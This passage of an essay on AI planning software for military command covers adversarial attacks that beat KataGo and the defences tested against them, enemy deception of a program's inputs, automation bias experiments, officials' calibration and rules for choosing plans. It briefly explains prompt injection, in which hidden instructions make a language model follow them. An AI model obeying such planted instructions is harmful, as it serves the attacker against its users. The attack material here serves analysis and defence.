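A military planning program may be harder to exploit than a Go program. An enemy usually can't play thousands of practice games against another country's headquarters, and may never obtain its software. The ring attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo when it hadn't trained specifically against them. Wang and colleagues also note that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

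But a person can learn the trick and use it elsewhere. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Other people have used the attack to beat several strong programs. An enemy could practise against a planning program similar to the one he expects to face and teach his officers what he learns.

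### Attempts to fix the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each. More search generally makes KataGo harder to beat, so the table includes the number of search steps. The attacker may differ between rows, even for the same program.

| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by the new attacker |
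|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. The original attacker stopped winning, but new attackers found variations, and one used an entirely different trick. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, a rule against repeating board positions then stopped it from recapturing, and the attacker revived a group of its own that had been almost certain to be captured. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that another attacker's win rate fell from 65%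 to 27% when KataGo increased its search from 4,096 steps to 65,536.

In the second defence, the researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated the process nine times. The final version of KataGo nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, then beat it 81% of the time at 512 steps. That attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps, so the defender's training had helped, but the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 steps.

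The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new network had the same weakness, which suggests that the original design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never learn to handle certain positions.

The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them once they were known. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attackers, or using methods that build up a set of strategies by adding best responses. They also point to methods that approximate an equilibrium, which have beaten professional poker players and mastered Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. They did not test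 whether any of these would protect a Go program.

These tests cover KataGo only up to May 2024, and newer versions may be harder to beat. Researchers are also looking for easier ways to find weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an attacker before searching for situations in which a program plays badly.

Military planners should test a program against opponents who can study it, practise against it and change their approach after each fix. Go has fixed rules, a visible board and few legal moves. A real enemy can act in many more unexpected ways, including by altering the data the program receives.

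### Decoys, concealment and false reports

The Go attackers could not hide any stones from KataGo. In war, the enemy can also corrupt *s*, the program's picture of the situation. Decoys add forces that don't exist, concealment keeps real forces out of the picture, and false reports put real forces in the wrong place.

Ordinary errors can make an estimate too high or too low, but an enemy who uses deception can choose which. Kott and Milks point out that he can steer the other side's analysis towards a wrong conclusion that he can partly predict. In the town example, an enemy who wants the attack to come from the north can hide his troops there and put dummy tanks in the south. The program will then recommend attacking from the north, where his troops are waiting. This is bad advice even if the program has correctly found the best plan for the situation described to it.

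Concealment is especially dangerous if a program treats an enemy it can't see as absent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a battalion is hiding in a wood, and a drone would find it 40% of the time if it were there. If the drone sees nothing, the chance that the battalion is there falls only to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 38%. A program that sets this chance to zero will overestimate the probability of success of every plan that passes the wood.

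Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies used several kinds of false evidence to make Germany expect the main invasion near Calais. They invented an army group in south-east England, supposedly under General George Patton, and supported the story with dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and double agents. One of these agents, Juan Pujol García, sent the Germans reports from more than 20 fictitious informants. Three days after the landings, he told them that Normandy was a diversion. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

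It is hard to say how much of that was due to the deception. Calais is at the narrowest part of the Channel, and German commanders had considered it a likely target anyway. People accept false evidence more easily when it supports what they already expect. The same applies to a program that starts with a strong estimate of the most likely enemy plan.

Planning software that uses language models can also take in text that an enemy wrote for it. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or message so that a language model follows them instead of treating them as information. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports training language models against attacking programs that also learned. The models became steadily better at resisting attacks held back for testing. But the attacking programs often settled on a narrow range of methods, so success against them does not guarantee success against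 an inventive human.

### Why deception can raise confidence

Pujol's invented informants made one false source look like many. If a program raises its confidence score with each agreeing report, the score may be highest when all the reports come from the enemy.

Suppose the intelligence staff in the town example starts with no idea which side the enemy will guard. Honest reports are right 80% of the time, and every report names the south. If the reports are honest and independent, each one multiplies the odds that the enemy will guard the south by 0.8/0.2, or four. The last column of the table allows for a 10% chance that the enemy controls every source and uses them all to name the wrong side.

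| Reports naming the south | Chance that the enemy guards the south, if all sources are honest | The same chance, allowing for deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 98% | 81% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 49% |

The first few reports raise the estimated chance of success in both columns. By the tenth, their agreement is suspicious, because ten honest reports that are each right 80% of the time would all be right only 11% of the time, while reports that the enemy controls would always agree. After ten reports, a program that ignores deception gives the northern attack a 90% chance of success, and one that allows for deception gives it 59%. If the enemy is guarding the north, the actual chance is 30%.

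Because sensors miss things and witnesses make mistakes, real reports usually contain gaps and contradictions. A careful deceiver can supply a story with neither. If a program measures its uncertainty by how much its sources disagree, that story will lower its estimated uncertainty.

The 10% in the example is itself a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance that the enemy controls every source were 1% instead, then after ten agreeing reports the chance that he guards the south would still be about 91%. An intelligence staff can estimate the chance of such control from the enemy's past behaviour, but an enemy who is good at deception may leave few known cases to count.

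### What independent sources and anomaly checks can do

Independent sources help because the enemy has to deceive each one separately. If he has a 30% chance of fooling each of three sources, a satellite, a radio intercept station and a scout, and the chances are independent, he fools all three only about 3% of the time. But a dummy headquarters with realistic vehicles, tracks and radio traffic may fool all three together, and the chance of that could be close to 30%.

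An analyst has to trace each report to its origin to find out whether the sources are independent. Ten reports that repeat one agent's message should count as one. Software can help if it records where each report came from, but it may not detect that the enemy controls two apparently unrelated agents.

Independent sources also do little against a feint, because the troops involved are real. Every sensor can report their positions correctly while the staff misunderstands their purpose. In the 2005 RAID experiments, none of the enemy's positions were hidden or false, yet both the software and the staff missed most of the feints.

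Anomaly checks flag reports that don't fit known patterns. They can catch a unit that appears in two places at once, a column of tanks that moves faster than tanks can drive, or a headquarters that sends messages but never receives supplies. They work best against careless deception, because an enemy who knows the normal pattern can copy it. They may also flag a genuine tactic because it is new.

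False alarms also limit the usefulness of checks for deception. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports are deceptive, and a check catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag about 59 reports, of which only nine are deceptive. A staff that discarded all 59 would lose about 50 true reports, and the one deceptive report it kept might be the best made of the ten. An enemy could also make a true report look suspicious so that the staff would ignore it.

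The commander can also look for evidence that is hard to fake. A patrol near the northern side of the town could check for troops there, and dummy tanks in the south would not return fire if shot at. But the patrol may also reveal to the enemy where the attack is coming from.

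## What do commanders and staffs do with the number?

A commander who receives an estimated probability of success must decide how far to trust it. Without software, officers and officials would make the estimate, so their record is the standard for judging the software.

### How often officials are right when they feel sure

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four military colleges in North America and Europe. Each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were about the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

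| Official's judgement | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

Even when officials gave a chance of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. They did know something about the subjects, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But they were overconfident, and 96% of them would have scored better by making every answer less certain.

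The officials were also too ready to believe whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two questions should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110% on average.

If officers judge plans in the same way, they will overestimate a plan's chance of success when asked only about success. To correct for this, a staff could ask one group for the chance of success and another for the chance of failure, then divide the first group's average by the sum of the two averages. If the averages were 75% and 35%, the corrected estimate would be 75/110, or about 68%. Friedman did not test this correction, but he recommends weighing several possibilities instead of judging one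 alone.

He did test a short piece of training. A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph showing this. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. That is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who always answered 50%. They also took the survey straight after reading, so the effect may not last.

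The survey measured quick answers rather than a planning staff's careful analysis. Friedman cites an earlier study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident. Careful analysis may reduce overconfidence or even reverse it, but commanders in a fight often have to rely on quick judgement. A program whose 90% forecasts came true 75% of the time would be overconfident, but still better calibrated than these officials' quick answers if the questions were equally hard.

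### Overconfidence and the decision to attack

In a wargame experiment published in 2006, Dominic Johnson and colleagues found that players overestimated how well they would do, and that the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so the experiment can't show that overconfidence caused the attacks, since aggressive people may just be more confident.

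Overconfidence can also have advantages. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) explores this with an agent-based model, a simulation of many actors that each follow simple rules. The paper describes how overconfidence might increase ambition and persistence, bluff opponents, and lead people to take risks that pay off overall despite some failures.

Accurate estimates can also lead people to take worthwhile risks. If a victory would gain three times as much as a defeat would lose, attacking brings a net gain on average whenever the chance of success is above 25%. A leader who correctly estimates a 40% chance will attack, just like one who wrongly believes it is 80%. Overconfidence therefore does better than accuracy only if it helps in some other way, such as by frightening the enemy. A commander can try to get that benefit by appearing confident while planning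 with an accurate estimate.

### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

In spring 2011, American intelligence officials thought Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on published accounts of the estimates President Obama's advisers gave him. The CIA officer leading the search put the chance at 95%, and the agency's Michael Morell put it at 60%. Most of the other estimates were about 80%, but some were as low as 40% or 30%.

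Obama complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" in a television interview quoted by WUSF (2014).

These figures were the chance that bin Laden was in the compound, not the raid's probability of success. If that chance was 70%, and the raid had an 80% chance of killing or capturing him if he was there, its probability of success was 56%.

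Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a leader can combine conflicting estimates into one. Suppose a person has to draw a red marble from one of two urns, without knowing which is which. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other 80% are. The chance of drawing red is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 40\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 80\% = 60\%$$

Anyone who acts as if the chance were lower is treating the first urn as more likely without reason. The same method gives 69% for four of the advisers' estimates (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%).

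Equal weights are only a starting point. The lowest estimate, 40%, came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would give it less weight. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%.

They suspect that Obama's lower figure reflected caution, or a habit of answering fifty-fifty when a question is confusing. Caution is reasonable when a failed raid could be disastrous, but they think it should affect the decision, not the probability estimate. A president who fears failure can demand a higher chance of success before ordering a raid, but if he also lowers the estimate, he counts the same fear twice.

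Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but anyone who knew both facts would be more worried than either analyst. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, combining them gives about 84%. In the Abbottabad debate, Morell said that the advisers had the same intelligence and differed because of their past experience. His own experience included the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

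Bin Laden was in the compound, and American forces killed him there. One event can't show which adviser was well calibrated, although this outcome makes 95% look better than 50%. Obama ordered the raid believing the odds were about even, so a higher estimate would probably have led to the same decision.

### Following wrong advice from a machine

When the estimate comes from software, automation bias can add to people's own overconfidence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people accept advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each person had five practice rounds and then ten timed ones. In most of the timed rounds, participants received a recommendation from an adviser after answering and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers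 randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser had finished training and testing, and whether the advice was right.

Participants switched answers 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well during practice also switched less often. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much. But these rates include switches from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

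A later experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), looked more directly at errors. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the picture, wrong advice from the AI led cadets to switch to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group.

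Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. The public had answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets also did much better in practice, answering 77% correctly compared with the public's 52%. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

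The cadets could also see the evidence on the screen. An officer can compare a wing with a picture, but can't tell from looking at a plan whether its chance of success is 72% or 42%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well military training protects people against a wrong estimate of a plan's chance of success.

It also didn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The Minab strike may have involved such an error, since some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. A planner could make the same mistake by assuming that a program would have flagged a missing bridge or an unlisted enemy unit.

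Making the software more accurate may not stop people from relying on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a tool give good advice 200 times may not check the next recommendation carefully. A more accurate tool could still do more good than harm, because it makes fewer mistakes.

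### Rejecting good advice

Rejecting a machine's good advice can be just as dangerous as following its bad advice. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame those accidents partly on an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

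Whether to follow a machine's advice depends on how accurate the machine and the officer are. Suppose an officer identifies aircraft correctly with probability *p* and the machine does so with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p) + p(1-q)}$$

If the officer is right 77% of the time and the machine 90%, the machine is right in 73% of their disagreements, so the officer should usually switch to the machine's answer. If the machine is right only 60% of the time, it is right in 31% of the disagreements, and the officer should usually keep the original answer.

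Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for rejecting a machine's advice despite good reasons to trust it. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44% of the easier rounds for cadets and 45% for the public, but these figures are probably much too high. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four-ninths of them, so cadets received advice in about 524 easier rounds. The researchers based the cadets' percentage on 516 rounds, nearly all of these, so they seem to have included cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. They also note that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

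The AI's advice was also right only about half the time, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random. The task had two possible answers, so the advice was no better than guessing. A cadet who was right 77% of the time would have done best to ignore it, although the participants had no way of knowing that. Testing whether officers use good advice well would require a machine that is more accurate than they are.

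### How to present an estimate

A program could report a 60% chance of success, or a chance between 40% and 80%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that if no part of the range is more credible than the rest, a commander should treat the range as equivalent to its midpoint. They also think a range makes it easier for leaders to overweight the pessimistic end. The Abbottabad debate is consistent with that view, but it is only one case.

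Planners sometimes need the possible success rates as well as their midpoint. Suppose a new type of missile works either 40% or 80% of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. A single missile then has a 60% chance of working. If an attack needs two missiles to work, its chance of success is the average of 16% (40% × 40%) and 64% (80% × 80%), which is 40%. Multiplying the midpoint by itself gives 36%, which is too low.

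Friedman and Zeckhauser would add a statement of how much new information could change the estimate. A commander may want to wait for a patrol's report if it could change the estimate a lot, but waiting gains nothing if no available source could change it.

**One recommendation or several.** Friedman's finding that paired answers add up to 110% supports showing more than one possibility. He also gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq imported before the 2003 war. In 2002, American analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. Asking for the probability of each use might have made the rocket explanation harder to dismiss.

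That evidence is about competing explanations rather than plans. Both aircraft experiments used an adviser that gave a single answer, so they can't show whether a list of plans would make officers more careful. A list might also make officers less careful, if they spend the available time comparing plans and never question the assumptions the plans share.

The aircraft experiments varied what people read about the adviser. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that it had undergone extensive testing and training as when they read that its testing was unfinished. For the young members of the public, the difference was not statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Paying attention to testing is generally sensible, but the "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other. A reassuring description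 can therefore increase reliance even when it is unrelated to accuracy.

Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. For a planning tool, this favours a short list of facts that an officer can check, such as "the bridge can carry tanks", over a long account of how the model works. The experiments did not test such a list.

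Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they had less time to check and the pictures hid more of the aircraft. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Switching may also have been reasonable when the picture alone wasn't enough to determine the answer.

Time still limits how carefully staffs can check each target. At Maven's average pace of about 340 targets a day in the Iran war, ten reviewers working twelve hours each and dividing the targets among them would have about 21 minutes per target. That might be enough to compare a target with a recent satellite image, but not to order a new image and wait for it.

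### The dispute over stating a number

Many officials prefer phrases such as "likely" because a percentage seems to claim too much knowledge. *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, a book chapter, argues that almost all important judgements in international politics are subjective. Anyone who calls such judgements meaningless must also accept that analysts' opinions about uncertain questions are worthless. If the judgements do contain some insight, an analyst can express it as a percentage.

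Vague words can also hide disagreement. In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the phrase later said he had meant about 30%. Kennedy's advisers took it to mean better odds than that, and the landing failed. If the officer had given that figure, Kennedy would have known that he expected the plan to fail.

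Critics reply that a number can make ignorance look like knowledge. *The Point Of Probabilities*, published on the economist John Kay's website, disputes the claim that Obama concluded the odds were fifty-fifty, and quotes Obama's complaint that his advisers' probabilities disguised uncertainty. On this reading, Obama was objecting to the use of probabilities rather than giving his own. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that nobody could have calculated the chance objectively. In their view, the percentage describes what an adviser believes, and Obama still had to decide whether those beliefs justified a raid.

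Experiments support part of each side's case. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* reports that national security professionals who received assessments as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more willing to gather information. But when participants made the estimates themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence. In Friedman's 2025 study, officials were clearly overconfident whether they used words or numbers.

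If planning software reported "likely" instead of 72%, the estimate would still come from the same model, with the same mistakes, and commanders would find it harder to see that two plans at 72% and 70% are nearly tied. Rounding the figure and stating where it came from is a better protection against false precision. A commander learns much more from "about 70%, from 1,000 simulated battles against one enemy plan" than from either "72.4%" or "likely".

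Numbers may also let people shift responsibility. If a headquarters tells its staff to approve any plan with an estimate above 70%, an officer who approves a bad plan can say that he followed the rule. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when procedures tell personnel to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the leaders who wrote the procedures, not with the operator's automation bias. None of these experiments measured whether commanders feel less responsible when a machine supplies the estimate.

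Vague language helps people avoid blame. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that some analysts reportedly hedge their estimates so that nobody can criticize them for a wrong prediction. An officer who called a plan "promising" can defend the word after almost any result. If a headquarters records the estimate, its source and who accepted it, investigators can later see who relied on which estimate.

Such records would also let a staff check its own calibration. One headquarters fights too few operations to test its estimates of overall success, but each operation involves many smaller predictions, such as whether a unit will arrive by 0600 or a bridge will be intact. Ten predictions in each of 20 exercises would give the staff 200 results, although those from the same exercise would not be fully independent. Testing officers directly is even easier. In Friedman's study, surveying a group, scoring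 the answers and giving each official personal feedback took about 20 minutes.

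## Is probability of success the right basis for the choice?

Training and good records can make a staff's estimates more accurate. But even a perfectly accurate probability of success leaves out what the force gains if the plan works and what it loses if the plan fails, which a commander also has to consider.

### What failure costs

Suppose a deep attack has an 80% chance of success and a limited attack has a 72% chance, and both figures are exactly right. Success is worth 100 to the commander in either case. If the deep attack fails, the enemy surrounds and destroys the force, at a cost of 200. If the limited attack fails, the troops return to their own lines with few casualties, at a cost of 10. Each plan's expected value, meaning its average result over many repetitions, is

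$$\text{Deep attack: } 0.80 \times 100 - 0.20 \times 200 = 40$$

$$\text{Limited attack: } 0.72 \times 100 - 0.28 \times 10 \approx 69$$

A program that picks the option with the highest probability of success recommends the deep attack, although the limited attack is much better on average. The deep attack would need about a 90% chance of success to match the limited attack's average result.

Ranking plans by probability of success always gives the same order as ranking them by expected value if every success gains the same amount, *V*, and every failure loses the same amount, *C*. A plan with probability of success *p* then has an expected value of *p*(*V* + *C*) − *C*, which rises with *p*. Choosing by probability alone therefore treats all failures as equally bad, whether the force withdraws in good order or the enemy destroys it.

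To find out how bad a commander considers a failure, a staff can ask him for the lowest chance of success at which he would attack instead of staying put. Suppose staying put has a value of 0. If he would accept the deep attack only above 67%, he considers its failure twice as bad as its success is good. If he would accept the limited attack above 9%, he considers its failure about a tenth as bad as its success is good. Economists call such values utilities because they reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as the results themselves. The expected-utility rule picks the plan with the highest average utility.

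Many officers would hesitate to assign a number to the loss of a battalion, but a rough judgement is often enough. With the other figures unchanged, the deep attack is better only if the harm from its failure is rated below 54, so the commander only has to decide whether losing the force would be at least about half as bad as success would be good.

### Changing the definition of success

A plan's rank can also depend on where the staff sets the threshold for success. Suppose a battalion can reach a river crossing by attacking along the road or by moving slowly through the hills.

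| Success criterion | Road | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| Take the crossing by 0600 | 75% | 55% |
| Take the crossing by noon | 78% | 85% |
| Take the crossing by 0600 with two-thirds of the battalion left | 45% | 52% |

The battle is the same in every row, but the road is better under the first criterion and the hills are better under the other two. The 0600 deadline makes sense if a relief column needs the crossing then, but it is a poor reason to send the battalion down the road if someone chose it only because it is a round number.

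Under a strict deadline, a five-minute delay also counts as a complete failure. The staff can avoid this by giving a late success partial credit. The hills are the better route if taking the crossing between 0600 and noon is worth more than about three-quarters of the value of taking it by 0600.

A staff that wants to report a high probability can get one by choosing an easier criterion, so the commander should set the criterion before anyone scores the plans. The criterion also has to measure something that matters. Gallitelli describes how the United States measured progress in Vietnam, where holding territory meant little, by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and the counts could not measure the enemy's determination to continue. He cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective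 measure of success. Counts of targets struck in Iran were also poor evidence of strategic success.

### Why a weaker side may gamble everything

Choosing by probability of success can also favour desperate gambles. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who is trying to reach a fixed sum, where each bet wins or loses the amount staked and the chance of winning is below one half. They proved that the gambler has the best chance of reaching the target with "bold play", which means always betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less (Schweinsberg, 2004, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*).

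Suppose a gambler has $5, needs $20 and wins each bet 40% of the time. With bold play, he bets everything each time and must win twice in a row, which happens 16% of the time. If he bets $1 at a time until he reaches $20 or has nothing left, his chance of reaching $20 is about 0.2%.

The reason is that he loses an average of 20 cents for every dollar he bets. He ends with either $20 or nothing, so if *P* is his chance of reaching $20 and *T* is the average total he bets,

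$$20P = 5 - 0.2T$$

With bold play, he bets $5 and then, 40% of the time, another $10. The average total he bets, *T*, is $9, which gives him a 16% chance of success. With $1 bets, *T* is almost $25, and the average loss is nearly all his money. A few large bets give him a better chance because he bets less in total.

The advice reverses when the odds are favourable. Schweinsberg cites Sheldon Ross's proof that the best strategy is then to bet the smallest possible amount each time. If the gambler wins 60% of his bets, he reaches $20 about 87% of the time with $1 bets, but only 36% of the time with bold play.

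By analogy, an army that expects to lose most engagements may have its best chance of victory in one large battle, while a stronger army may do better with many small ones. But a gamble that offers the best chance of reaching a target may still not be worth taking. Bold play leaves the gambler with $3.20 on average, less than the $5 he started with. Playing is worthwhile only if $20 is worth more than 6.25 times as much to him as $5, perhaps because he needs $20 for a ticket home.

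A commander might have to choose between withdrawing with his force intact and making a last attack with a 16% chance of success. If success means taking a town, withdrawing has a 0% chance. A program that maximizes the probability of success will recommend the attack, even if a failed attack would destroy the force and the town is not very important.

A deadline may not discourage such gambles. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* reports that bold play remains the best strategy in some unfavourable games with limited playing time and continuously adjustable stakes.

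Schweinsberg notes, however, that bold play may not be best if the odds depend on how much money the gambler has, and an army's odds usually do depend on its size. A cap on each bet can also change the best strategy. Suppose a gambler has $49, needs $100 and can bet at most $30. If he loses a $30 bet, three wins will take him only to $98, but if he loses a $29 bet, three wins can take him to $100. When wins are rare enough, the smaller bet is better. A commander who can send only one brigade at a time over a bridge also faces a cap, so committing the largest possible force each time may not give him the best chance.

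### When one threshold is what matters

Some missions have a single threshold that matters far more than anything else. An air-defence crew facing a nuclear missile has to stop it, and the cost of the interceptors hardly matters. A force evacuating an embassy may have to get everyone out before the airport closes. If all successes are about equally good and all failures about equally bad, maximizing the probability of success gives the same choice as maximizing expected utility, and planners don't have to agree on how much each result is worth.

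Choosing the option with the highest probability of success is also a simple rule. Staffs can check a series of predictions against what happened, but they can't use records of battles to determine whether the penalty for a failure should have been 200 or 50.

Higher headquarters may also have good reasons for setting a strict criterion. A battalion told to hold a bridge until dark may not know that three divisions need to cross it. If the battalion's commander gives too much weight to his own casualties, he might choose a plan that is better for his unit and worse for the army.

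A compromise is to set a minimum chance of success and choose the plan with the lowest losses among those that meet it. With a minimum of 70%, both attacks in the first example qualify, and the limited attack is chosen because it loses much less when it fails. Raising the minimum to 75% leaves only the deep attack. The minimum can therefore decide which plan is chosen, so the commander should see which plans each possible minimum would rule out.

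### Civilian harm and escalation

A program can weigh civilian harm against a plan's merits, or reject any plan that exceeds a set limit on harm. Maathuis and Ambtman take the first approach by making proportionality one of the criteria in a weighted total, so a plan can make up for a poor mark on it with a good one on another criterion, such as surprise. The law of armed conflict doesn't allow this, because it forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. A staff should therefore drop unlawful plans before it compares the rest.

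A limit on civilian harm alone gives no reason to reduce harm below that limit. Suppose one lawful plan has an 80% chance of success and would kill 40 civilians on average, while another has a 76% chance and would kill five. If both are within the limit, choosing by probability favours the first, which is 4 percentage points more likely to succeed but would kill 35 more civilians on average. If the plans are otherwise equal, a commander who chooses the first is treating success as worth more than 35 / 0.04, or 875, civilian lives. Stating this implicit valuation makes the choice easier to question.

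Averages can also hide a small chance of disaster. A plan that kills nobody 99% of the time and 500 people 1% of the time has the same average as one that always kills five. A staff that wants to avoid mass casualties could also limit the chance of killing more than a set number of people.

Escalation raises the same problem, with even less evidence available. Suppose the deep attack has a 3% chance of bringing a neighbouring power into the war, and the limited attack has a 0.5% chance. If success is valued at 100, the deep attack's 8-point advantage in probability of success is worth 8, leaving aside the other harms of failure. The extra 2.5-point risk of a wider war outweighs that advantage if the harm of a wider war is greater than 320 on the same scale. Many leaders would consider a wider war far worse than that, but no staff has enough similar cases to tell a 3% risk from a 0.5% risk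 reliably.

Governments can instead set a limit that does not depend on estimates of probability, such as forbidding strikes across a border. Such a limit is easier to follow, and military staff are less able to argue it away with a convenient estimate. But it can rule out a valuable, low-risk operation, and a plan that stays within it may still provoke the other side.

### Three plans and three enemies

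So far, we have assumed that the staff knows the probability of success. Under deep uncertainty, it doesn't know, or can't agree on, the right model or probabilities. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain that people may be unsure what a model should include, which equations it should use, or what numbers to put into it. For example, a staff might know exactly where the enemy is and still disagree about how he will fight.

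Suppose planning officers have three models of the enemy. In the first, the enemy holds its line. In the second, it counterattacks, and in the third, it has a hidden reserve. The table shows each plan's chance of success under each model.

| Plan | Holds his line | Counterattacks | Hidden reserve | Weighted average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 20% | 74% | 20% | 35 points |
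| B | 70% | 65% | 55% | 67% | 55% | 20 points |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40 points |

The weighted average weights the three models at 60%, 30% and 10%. For plan A, it is 0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, this average is also the plan's expected utility, so the expected-utility rule picks plan A.

Minimax looks only at the worst cases, so it needs no weights, and it picks plan B.

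Minimax regret compares each plan with the best one for the enemy who actually appears. If the enemy holds his line, plan B succeeds 70% of the time and plan A would have succeeded 90% of the time, so B's regret is 20 points. Under the other two models, B is the best plan and has no regret. If *u*(*a*, *j*) is the chance of success of plan *a* under model *j*, the plan's largest regret is

$$R(a) = \max_j \left[\max_b u(b,j) - u(a,j)\right]$$

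and the rule picks the plan for which this is smallest. That is B again, because A's regret reaches 35 points if there is a hidden reserve.

The staff may not need exact weights to choose between A and B. If the first two models keep their ratio of 2 to 1 and the hidden reserve has weight *w*, the chances of success are

$$A = 80\% - 60\%\times w, \qquad B \approx 68.3\% - 13.3\%\times w$$

The two plans are equal at 65% when *w* is 25%, and B is better when *w* is higher. Two officers who put the chance of a hidden reserve at 5% and 20% should both choose A, even though they disagree about the enemy. If their estimates are 10% and 40%, they should choose different plans, and it may be worth sending a patrol to look for the reserve.

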